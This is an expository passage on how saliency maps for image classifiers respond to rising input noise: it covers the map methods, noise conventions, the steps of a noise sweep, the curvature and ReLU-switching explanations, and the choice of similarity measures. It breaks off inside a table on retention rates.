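# How saliency maps respond to increasing input noise, and how that response is scored

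## What saliency maps are and how the noise test works

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks with millions of weights, and a person can learn very little from those weights about why a photograph was classified as "gazelle" rather than "impala". A saliency map is one attempt to explain such a prediction. It is an array that scores each pixel or region of the image by its influence on the classifier's output, and researchers usually display it as a heatmap.

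In a noise test, an experimenter adds random noise to the image, recomputes the saliency map, measures how much it differs from the original, and repeats this with stronger noise. The test matters partly because real cameras produce noise, especially in poor light. Also, if noise too faint to see changes the map substantially, anyone who relied on the original map has reason to question what it was evidence of.

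### What a map claims to show

The network gives class $c$ a score $S_c(x)$ on image $x$. A saliency map is specific to one image and one class, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" on the same photograph can differ. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined the class saliency map for deep networks as a ranking of the pixels by their influence on $S_c$. They interpreted a high value as meaning that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

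Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest, their error was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but its training included object locations and theirs did not. A saliency map, however, is meant to show what contributes to the network's prediction, which may include more than the object. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may also contribute to the prediction, so a map that highlights the leaf could be correct about the network.

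### The map methods

The oldest method in common use is the input gradient, $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel's value. One backward pass through the network computes it. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels.

Integrated Gradients addresses a weakness of the plain gradient: where the score has levelled off, the gradient is zero even for a pixel that did much to raise it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the real image:

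$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values across all pixels sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. A pixel equal to the baseline always gets a value of zero, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background never shows up in the map.

SmoothGrad adds noise to the image on purpose, many times over, and averages the resulting maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write it as

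$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

and saw little visible change beyond about 50 samples. As *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out, SmoothGrad is an extension that fits any gradient-based method, so "SmoothGrad" on its own normally means the smoothed input gradient. Its noise is part of the map method, and a noise test of SmoothGrad adds a second dose from outside.

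Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass handles ReLU units, which most networks contain. These units let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal wherever a unit's input was negative, and guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed the method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), where they state that the result is not a true gradient.

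*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that works at a coarser scale, using the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a small grid of responses for each feature it has learned. The method weights each grid by the average gradient flowing into it, adds the weighted grids and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The related methods Grad-CAM++, XGradCAM and HiResCAM use the gradients differently. Ablation-CAM finds the weights by switching features off, and Eigen-CAM takes the dominant pattern in the layer without reference to any class.

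LIME makes a saliency map without using gradients. It cuts the image into patches of similar colour, hides random subsets of them, and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and uses the fitted weights as the map.

### Kinds of noise

Gaussian noise adds a random value to each pixel, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) associates it with low light. Unlike the other two kinds of noise that affect every pixel, Gaussian noise is equally strong in dark and bright areas.

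Poisson noise, or shot noise, occurs because light arrives in discrete photons. If a fully white pixel collects λ photons on average, a pixel of brightness $x$ collects about λx, and the standard deviation of its measured brightness is $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$. With λ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.09 at brightness 0.8 and 0.045 at brightness 0.2. Speckle noise grows faster with brightness because it multiplies the Gaussian draw by the pixel value before adding it. At σ = 0.1, the same two pixels receive noise with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.02.

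Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random few pixels fully white or fully black and leaves most unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a colour version called impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. The noise parameter is the fraction of pixels affected, not σ.

### Why reported noise levels are hard to compare

A noise level of "0.01" can mean several things, and papers do not always specify which. The most common mistake is to confuse variance with standard deviation. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of the Grad-CAM family with Gaussian noise of variance 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.01. For pixel values from 0 to 1, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.022, 0.077 and 0.1. Reading the variance of 0.01 as a standard deviation would therefore understate the noise tenfold.

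The pixel scale matters just as much. On images stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, noise with a variance of 0.01 would have a standard deviation of a tenth of one grey level, and rounding would remove it. Readers therefore have to infer that these settings only make sense for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The effect of the noise also depends on when it is added. Most networks receive normalised images, which are made by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, that divisor is usually about 0.23, so noise of σ = 0.1 added after normalisation is equivalent to σ = 0.023 on the original image. Resizing has an effect too. If software enlarges a 32 by 32 image to 224 by 224 after the noise is added, each noisy pixel becomes a blotch about seven pixels wide instead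 of fine grain.

Smilkov and colleagues give the noise level as a percentage, $\sigma/(x_{max}-x_{min})$, and found that 10% to 20% works well for SmoothGrad. The table converts these conventions to a common scale.

| Setting as reported | σ on the 0–1 scale | σ on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.0005 (Sarkar and colleagues, "low") | 0.022 | 5.7 |
| Variance 0.006 ("medium") | 0.077 | 19.8 |
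| Variance 0.01 ("high") | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| 10% of a full 0–1 range (Smilkov and colleagues) | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| 20% of a full 0–1 range | 0.2 | 51 |
| σ = 0.1, added after dividing by 0.23 | 0.023 | 5.9 |

So the noise level that counts as "high" in one paper is the bottom of the range recommended in another for making maps look better. Words like "mild" and "severe" mean little without a σ value, and so do severity grades such as the five steps that Hendrycks and Dietterich define for each corruption.

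Equal settings also don't mean equal amounts of noise across noise types. Sarkar and colleagues use 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.01 for salt-and-pepper noise too, but there each number is the fraction of pixels altered. The lowest setting alters about 25 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and the highest about 500. Their Poisson noise has no adjustable parameter, so it gives a single point rather than a curve.

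Adding noise pushes some pixels below 0 or above 1, and the experimenter must decide whether to leave them there or clip them to the nearest limit. Clipping changes the noise distribution. For example, noise at σ = 0.1 can then only brighten a black pixel, so the pixel's average rises to 0.04 and its standard deviation shrinks to about 0.06. If the values aren't clipped, the network receives brightnesses that no real image contains. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps SmoothGrad's noisy images within the 0–1 range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the visual noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to out-of-range samples, and puts the proportion of this "inherent noise" as high as 12.62%. Experimenters should at least report whether they clipped the noisy images.

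### The noise sweep, step by step

A noise sweep recomputes the map at a series of rising noise levels. Details vary between papers, but a complete version runs as follows.

1. Compute the clean map, the map for the original image, and fix the class it refers to. This is usually the class that the network predicts for the clean image.
2. Choose the noise levels. They should start near zero and reach a point where the classifier begins to fail, for example σ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
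3. At each level, draw several independent noise samples and add each to the original image.
4. Recompute the map for every noisy image, with the same method, settings and class. These are the noisy maps. Record the predicted class and its probability as well.
5. Compare each noisy map with the clean map through a similarity measure, a function that returns one number for a pair of maps, such as a correlation.
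6. Average the similarities over the noise samples and then over the images, and keep the spread as well as the mean.
7. Plot average similarity against noise level. The result is the degradation curve.

In symbols, with $N$ images, $K$ noise samples per image, a similarity measure $s$ and standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the curve is

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s\big(M(x_i),\, M(x_i + \sigma\varepsilon_{ik})\big)$$

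NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation* gives a small worked example that uses blur instead of noise. It is a tutorial for the Natural Robustness Toolkit, a software package that degrades images to test vision models. The tutorial blurs two tiny photographs, one of a cat and one of a ship, at three strengths. It recomputes the maps by sliding a small grey window over each image to see which covered spots change the output. For the ship, the correlation with the clean map, the one for the unblurred image, falls from 1 to 0.50, then 0.36, then 0.05. For the cat, it is already −0.09 at the mildest blur. Two images are too few to generalize from, but they show that an average over images could hide large differences between them. The results also depend on the similarity measure. By the tutorial's other measure, a scaled sum of squared differences, the ship's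 map is closer to the clean one at the second strength than at the first.

Blur of a fixed strength gives the same image every time, so one run per level is enough, but noise needs several. Two noisy copies at the same σ have different grain, and the map may change little under one and a lot under the other. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient at one pixel along a short path from an image to a noisy copy at σ = 0.01. The gradient changed substantially along the way, although a person could not tell the two end images apart and the network classified every image on the path correctly. A single draw is therefore weak evidence of how the map responds to a given noise level. If similarities vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 25 draws has a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to tell most curves apart.

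Sarkar and colleagues make one noisy copy of each image per setting and rely on 1,000 images per dataset to average out random variation in the noise. This is defensible for comparing methods on average, but it cannot support a claim about any particular image or distinguish images with fragile maps from those that received an unlucky noise sample.

LIME and SmoothGrad draw new random samples on each run, so two runs on the same clean image give slightly different maps. The similarity between those maps is the highest the curve can realistically reach. An experimenter who doesn't measure it may blame the image noise for variation that was already there at σ = 0.

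The classifier's accuracy should be plotted alongside map similarity, because the same drop in similarity can mean different things depending on accuracy. Suppose similarity drops from 0.9 to 0.4 between σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2. If accuracy hardly changes over that range, the maps have changed while the classifier's decisions have mostly stayed the same, and that needs explaining. But if accuracy has collapsed, the network is responding to the images quite differently, so a good map should change too.

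The retention rate is the share of noisy images that keep the prediction made on the clean image, right or wrong. It is more closely related to the saliency map than accuracy, which compares predictions with the true labels. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the complement of the retention rate, which they call the flip probability, on sequences of more than 30 frames that start from the clean image. A clean and a noisy image with the same top class form a prediction-preserving pair, and many studies compute similarity only on such pairs. This removes the most obvious confounder, a change in the predicted class, but the network's confidence can still fall. It also changes the sample as σ rises, because the images that still qualify at strong noise are the ones that are easy for the network to classify.

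### Stability and faithfulness

A degradation curve measures stability, or whether the map stays the same as noise increases. It does not measure faithfulness, the degree to which the map reflects what the model's output depends on. A method that returned the same bright disc in the middle of every image would score perfectly in any noise sweep but carry no information about any network. Eigen-CAM comes close to this in practice. Sarkar and colleagues found that its maps stayed almost the same under noise, even when the noise had changed the predicted class.

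A saliency map can also be accurate but unstable. The input gradient is by definition the exact local slope of the class score, so if that slope differs sharply between two nearly identical images, an accurate gradient map must differ too. The slope may still not be a good account of what the network relies on, though Smilkov and colleagues leave open the possibility that scattered, random-looking pixels really are central to the decision. More generally, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate faults in the map method from faults in the model or artefacts of the altered images.

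Three other procedures are easily confused with the noise sweep, which keeps the network fixed, adds noise to the image without regard to the model or the map, and measures how the map changes on average. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed for a particular model to do the most harm. A deletion curve removes or alters pixels in order of their saliency and tracks the class score to test faithfulness. Weight randomisation keeps the image and replaces the network's trained weights with random ones to test whether the map depends on what the network has learned.

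## Why a saliency map changes when noise is added

A classifier can give nearly the same scores to an image and its noisy copy even when their saliency maps look quite different. For the input gradient, this mostly follows from calculus. Understanding that case first makes the other saliency methods easier to understand.

### The response to weak noise

The input gradient $M(x)$ holds the slope of the class score at each pixel. How those slopes change from one image to a nearby one depends on the second derivatives of the score, which form a matrix $H$ with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S_c/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. Each entry is the rate at which the map value at pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use the first-order approximation

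$$M(x+\delta) - M(x) \approx H\delta$$

for a small perturbation δ. In a linear classifier $H$ is zero, so the map for a class is the same on every image and noise cannot move it.

Now let δ be Gaussian noise, independent from pixel to pixel, with standard deviation σ. The change at pixel $i$ is $\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$. It averages zero, and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, because the cross terms between independent noise values cancel on average. Adding up over all pixels gives

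$$\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2$$

Under weak noise, the typical change in the map is proportional to σ. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) use the same identity to estimate the sum of the squared entries of $H$. They multiply $H$ by random Gaussian vectors and average the squared lengths of the results, because computing $H$ in full would take one backward pass per input pixel.

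An example with two pixels, A and B, shows what the formula implies. Measure each pixel as a deviation from its value in the clean image, and let the class score be $S = x_A + x_B + 5x_B^2$. At the clean image the gradient is (1, 1), so the map rates the two pixels equally. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

At σ = 0.1, B's map value has a standard deviation of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, as large as the value itself, while A's map value doesn't change. B's value turns negative in about 16% of noisy copies and is smaller in magnitude than A's in about 48%, so each pixel ranks higher about half the time. The score has a standard deviation of only 0.16, so if the runner-up class stayed a full point behind, the prediction would almost never change.

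How much a pixel's saliency changes under noise therefore depends on how curved the pixel's effect on the score is, not on how important the pixel is. The map rates A and B as equally important, but only B is unstable, because only B's effect on the score is curved. A pixel's saliency would stay steady despite a large gradient if its effect were linear, and would change despite a tiny gradient if its effect were strongly curved. The steady parts of a map are therefore not necessarily the parts the classifier relies on most.

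Noise on one pixel can also change the map value of another. If the score is $x_A x_B$, the gradient is $(x_B, x_A)$, so noise on pixel A changes only the map value of pixel B. In an image, noise confined to the background could in principle change the map on the object.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, after covering the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient on the patch was not zero. They take this as evidence that gradient maps can be inaccurate. Alternatively, the network may never have fully learned to ignore the patch, in which case its score did depend slightly on those pixels and the gradient was accurate. On either reading,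 the map contains values unrelated to evidence for the class, and noise can change them like any others.

### Why the map moves more than the score

Suppose the score contains a small ripple, $0.01\sin(100x)$, on top of its main trend. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01, which is too little to show up in any accuracy figure. But its slope swings between −1 and 1, and its second derivative reaches 100. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that taking a gradient multiplies each frequency component of a function by its frequency, so the gradient acts as a high-pass filter on the function the network computes. Training penalises wrong predictions and does little to remove fine ripples that don't change predictions.

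Random noise changes a saliency map much less than a perturbation designed to change it. Ghorbani and colleagues show this for a model with a single unit, $S = q(w^\top x)$, where a perturbation $\delta$ changes every map value by the same relative amount, $w^\top\delta\; q''/q'$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel, $w^\top\delta$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|$, which doesn't depend on the number of pixels if $\|w\|$ is fixed. If a perturbation instead shifts every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up across pixels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with weights of equal size, such a perturbation changes the map about 390 times as much as typical random noise of the same strength per pixel.

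In the single-unit model, the gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so noise can make the whole map stronger or weaker but can't change its pattern. A rank correlation between the clean and noisy maps would stay at 1 as long as the multiplier kept its sign. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two units with different weights that respond differently to the same noise.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested random perturbations as a baseline on 512 ImageNet images, changing every pixel by plus or minus 8, or about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale if their pixel values run from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods they tested, which included the input gradient and Integrated Gradients. Chance overlap would be about 2%, so the maps were still related. They attribute the change to the network rather than to a fault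 in the methods, because each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that sensitivity differs between the two images.

### ReLU networks and switching points

The derivation so far assumes a smooth score, but a ReLU network's score is made of linear pieces. Inside each piece $H$ is zero, so the formula predicts no change. This is true only until the noise moves the image across a border into another piece, where some unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. Dombrowski et al. (2020) treat the second derivative of a ReLU as a Dirac spike, which is zero everywhere except at the switching point and has a total area of one, so all of the network's curvature is at the switching points.

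For a network with one hidden layer and score $S = \sum_k a_k\,\text{ReLU}(w_k^\top x + b_k)$, the gradient saliency map is the sum of $a_k w_k$ over the units that are on. When noise switches unit $k$ on or off, the map jumps, gaining or losing exactly $a_k w_k$.

Noise switches a unit when it carries the image across the unit's switching boundary, so only movement perpendicular to that boundary matters. Noise at σ = 0.1 moves a 224 by 224 colour image a total distance of about 39, but this movement is spread over some 150,000 dimensions and has a standard deviation of just 0.1 along any one direction. If the image lies at distance $t$ from the boundary, the probability that noise carries it across is $\Phi(-t/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a unit whose boundary is 0.1 away, the probability is 2.3% at σ = 0.05, 15.9% at σ = 0.1 and 30.9% at σ = 0.2. It never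 exceeds 50%, because half of all noise draws push the image away from the boundary.

These probabilities explain the typical shape of a degradation curve. At σ = 0.02 the crossing probability is below one in a million, so the map stays the same and the curve is flat. The probability rises fastest when σ is about 0.7 times the distance, here 0.07, so the curve is steep around that point. The curve then levels off because further noise adds little to the probability. Doubling σ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises it by only nine percentage points.

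The flat start requires that no important unit be very close, but a real network has many thousands of units at many different distances. If the distances are spread evenly from zero upwards, the expected number of crossings is proportional to σ even when σ is small. If the jumps are also unrelated to one another, the squared change in the map is proportional to σ, so the typical change is proportional to the square root of σ. The map would then change about a third as much at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 0.1, compared with a tenth as much in a smooth network. A gradient map in a ReLU network can therefore lose much of its similarity to the noise-free map at noise levels too faint to see.

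Which of the two shapes to expect depends on where the boundaries lie, and the evidence on that is incomplete. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that in networks with random weights, the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units. This limit allows very small distances in a large network. In the paper's experiments, the distance stayed roughly constant during training. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2020) instead reports that boundaries tend to move away from the training images, though spheres around those images tend to contain more linear pieces than spheres elsewhere. If the second paper is right, maps of training images should hold steady briefly as noise increases, then change quickly. But the distance to the nearest boundary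 isn't enough to predict when a map will noticeably change, because one unit switching among a million usually has too small an effect.

### Depth and shattered gradients

In a deep ReLU network, a path contributes to the gradient only if all of its units are on. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects gradients in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They took a toy network with one number as input, one number as output, 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights, and computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled Brownian motion, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next, only 0.016 away.

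The theorem explains this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network whose units are all on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. In a randomly initialised network, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths they share. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Then, at every layer, half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, and the correlation after $L$ layers is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

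Independent coin flips would produce a quarter, so the theorem applies to inputs far enough apart that their switching patterns are unrelated. An image and its slightly noisy copy are much closer than that, but the same path counting works for them too. If a share $r$ of the active units in each layer stays on, the correlation is about $r^L$. The table takes $r$ from the crossing probabilities above, for a hypothetical network in which every unit is as likely to switch as the unit at distance 0.1.

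| Noise level σ | Units that switch | Correlation, 1 layer | 5 layers | 20 layers | 20 layers with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 30.9% | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.0006 | 0.04 |
| Upper limit | 50% | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 0.003 |

In deeper networks, a modest amount of switching removes nearly all of the correlation, and the steep part of the curve occurs at weaker noise.

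The last column concerns residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output through a skip connection. The skip connection contains no ReLU, so nothing on it can switch. For two inputs with unrelated switching patterns, the correlation per layer rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the average of the skip connection's 1 and the ReLU branch's 1/2. The correlation still decays exponentially, as $(3/4)^L$. It falls far more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, when the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β and uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. For a 100-layer residual network of this kind, Balduzzi and colleagues' model gives a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

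All of this describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Mehrpanah and colleagues give some evidence on trained networks. They measured the fine-grained spatial variation in the gradient maps as an indirect sign of how sharply the network's function changes. Depth had little effect on this variation, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalisation increased it considerably. They note that this still has to be reconciled with the earlier result.

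The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Their main experiments used networks of three to five layers, and the graininess of one map is a different quantity from the correlation between two maps. The two papers' findings on batch normalisation in plain networks are consistent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, most units deep in the network are either always on or always off, while with it, most are on for about half the inputs. When more units can switch, noise can alter the gradient in more ways. Still, $1/2^L$ is not a reliable prediction for a trained classifier.

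### The curvature of equal-score surfaces

A geometric version of the argument explains why the map can change while the output stays almost the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered ImageNet photographs by amounts a person could hardly see, until the saliency map of a dog picture, for example, matched that of a cat picture. The classification never changed, and the network's outputs barely did.

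Consider all the images that receive the same class score as the clean one. Together they form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it, much as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. If two neighbouring images on the surface have very different gradients, the surface must bend sharply between them. Its principal curvatures measure how sharply it bends in each direction. For a network with softplus units, which are ReLUs with a rounded corner, the 2019 paper proves that

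$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, and $d$ is the distance between the two images along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the weights, and β (unrelated to the β in residual networks) sets how sharp the softplus's rounded corner is. As β grows, the softplus approaches a ReLU, the curvature at the kinks becomes infinite, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The bound also depends on $d$, which can be large even for two images that look identical if the surface is strongly curved.

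Much of the argument about deliberate manipulation also applies to random noise. Of the roughly 150,000 directions in which an image can change, only the gradient direction changes the score to first order. Nearly all of the noise therefore lies along the surface of constant score, where the gradient can change direction. An attacker needs one sharply curved direction, while the effect of random noise depends on the sum of the squared curvatures over all directions. A surface that curves sharply in ten directions and is flat in the rest would be easy to manipulate but fairly insensitive to noise, so the bound can greatly overestimate how much a saliency map changes in a noise sweep.

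Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) drop the condition that the score stays constant. They bound the change in the map along any path by the length of the path times the largest value of $\sqrt{\sum H_{ij}^2}$ anywhere. They also test the idea with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. As σ rose from 0.005 to 0.025 of the pixel range, accuracy fell only mildly, but the gradient maps became much less similar to those for the clean images. At 0.025, the average correlation between clean and noisy maps was 0.32. Networks trained to have lower curvature reached 0.73 at the same noise level. This is better evidence than the bounds because it shows that reducing the curvature reduces the instability, although the changes to training surely altered the networks in other ways too.

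This explanation fits convolutional networks better than transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a vision transformer twice, once with ReLU and once with GELU, a similar but smooth function. The ReLU version had slightly smoother gradient maps, although the reasoning above implies they should have been grainier. The choice between a transformer and a convolutional network also affected the maps more than the choice between ReLU and GELU.

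### Why other map methods respond differently

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the image, so a jump in the gradient at any single point has limited effect. Adding noise δ to the image also moves the path less near the baseline, since a point a fraction α of the way along moves by only αδ. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derive a bound for a single-unit model in which this smaller movement appears as a factor of ½ in front of the curvature term. Their bound has another term that involves only the slope of the score, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which noise also changes. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel's distance is zero, and noise usually makes it nonzero.

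If the baseline in the two-pixel example is one unit below the clean image in both pixels, Integrated Gradients gives A a value of 1 and B a value of −4. At σ = 0.1, A's value fluctuates by 0.1, or 10% of its size, and B's by about 0.12, or 3%. B was very unstable in the gradient map, but here it is steadier than A relative to its value. The image and the model are the same in both cases, so a claim that a pixel's importance is unstable only makes sense for a particular map method.

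Grad-CAM avoids most of this problem by working late in the network. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, only average pooling and one linear layer come after the last convolutional block. The class score (before conversion to a probability) is therefore linear in that block's output, so the gradients that Grad-CAM uses as weights are the same for every image and noise can't affect them. Noise can still change the feature responses, but these vary continuously, because a ReLU's slope jumps at its switching point while its output doesn't. In older networks with more ReLU layers after the last convolution, noise does affect the weights. But Grad-CAM computes each weight by averaging gradients over the whole grid, which for a 7 by 7 grid would shrink independent fluctuations by a factor of seven.

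The coarse grid also hides small changes. For a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the enlarged map shows about 50,000 pixel values derived from 49 numbers. If the network's sensitivity changes from one pixel to its neighbour, a gradient map would be disrupted, but the coarse map doesn't show the change. Coarse maps therefore change less partly because they contain less detail. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM shifted the average spatial frequency of the map by about half compared with the plain gradient, the largest shift of any method they tried on that network. They use this shift as a rough measure of lost faithfulness. At the least, it means a steady Grad-CAM map doesn't imply a steady underlying gradient.

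Guided backpropagation maps change less than gradient maps when noise is added. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. Moderate noise leaves the main edges of a photograph in place, so a map that largely redraws those edges will also change little, whether or not it explains the decision.

SmoothGrad's averaging flattens the fine ripples that make the plain gradient volatile. LIME takes no derivatives. It hides whole patches, a step so large that the ripple from earlier contributes at most 0.02, whereas it contributes a slope of 1 to the gradient. But LIME adds its own sampling noise. Suppose it hides each patch half the time, and its linear model leaves an unexplained scatter of 0.1 in the class score. The standard error of each patch's weight is then about 0.02 with 100 random samples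 and about 0.006 with 1,000. If the typical patch has a weight of 0.03, the ranking from 100 samples will differ between runs even without noise in the image. Image noise can also shift the borders of the patches, which depend on colour. The maps made with and without image noise then no longer score the same regions, and they may differ even if the network's behaviour has hardly changed.

### When the noise is strong

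At high noise levels the approximation $H\delta$ fails, because the second derivatives at the clean image predict the network's behaviour poorly far from that image. More fundamentally, the noisy image no longer resembles anything in the training set. Natural photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of pixel arrays, and random noise moves an image almost directly out of it. Training on photographs fixes the network's scores within that part but leaves them largely unconstrained elsewhere.

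*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) makes this precise with a theorem from differential geometry. A function defined on a lower-dimensional surface, such as the set of natural images, can be extended to the whole space in many ways, and its derivatives perpendicular to the surface can take any values. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every photograph and still have different gradient maps and degradation curves. The theorem shows only that such pairs can exist, not how much ordinary training runs differ. Still, it implies that results at the high-noise end of a sweep depend heavily on how the network extrapolates beyond natural images.

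When the noise is strong enough, it mostly determines which units are active, so the noisy map is close to the saliency map of an image of pure noise. The similarity curve then levels off at the similarity between the clean map and maps of pure noise, which need not be zero. In a convolutional network, for example, fewer filter positions cover pixels at the border of the image than pixels in the middle, so gradients tend to be weaker at the border whatever the image shows. If a curve levels off at 0.2, patterns like this may account for all of the remaining similarity, even if the noisy map no longer responds to the object.

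## Comparing the clean map with the noisy map

A degradation curve reduces each pair of maps to a single number. The meaning of that number depends on the similarity measure and on which maps the experimenter compares when noise changes the predicted class. Either choice can make the same method look stable or unstable.

### When noise changes the predicted class

A network may predict "gazelle" for a clean photograph and "impala" for a noisy copy. The experimenter can then compare the "gazelle" maps for both images, compare the clean image's "gazelle" map with the noisy image's "impala" map, or drop the pair.

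Comparing the two gazelle maps shows how noise changed each pixel's influence on the gazelle score. Comparing gazelle with impala shows what a user would see if the software always explained the top class, but it mixes the effect of the noise with the difference between the classes. In a linear classifier, for example, noise leaves the gradient map for each class unchanged, so the two gazelle maps are identical. The gazelle and impala maps differ, but only as much as they did on the clean image. Anyone who compares maps across classes should therefore also report how similar the two classes' maps were on the clean image. For Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, both comparisons give the same result.

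Dropping the pair limits the measurement to cases where the top class stayed the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) do this in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, a benchmark of map stability. They argue that a map explains a specific prediction, so comparing maps across two predictions measures the model's sensitivity rather than the fragility of the explanation. This is a good reason not to compare the gazelle map with the impala map, but a weaker reason not to compare the two gazelle maps, because the model computes a gazelle score whether or not gazelle is the top class. Still, an accurate map may rightly change when the prediction does, so some scores treat these pairs separately and rate maps higher if they change with the prediction.

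### How dropping pairs changes the sample

With $\hat y$ for the predicted class, the retention rate at noise level σ is

$$R(\sigma)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i+\sigma\varepsilon_{ik})=\hat y(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the class is unchanged and 0 otherwise. A curve that leaves out changed predictions averages over only this share of the noisy images, which in some of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's conditions is below 1%.

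Strong noise mostly removes hard images from this sample, which can distort the curve. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of easy and hard images, with less stable maps for the hard ones.

| σ | Easy images: kept, similarity | Hard images: kept, similarity | Retention rate | Average over kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0.80 | 90%, 0.40 | 95% | 0.61 |
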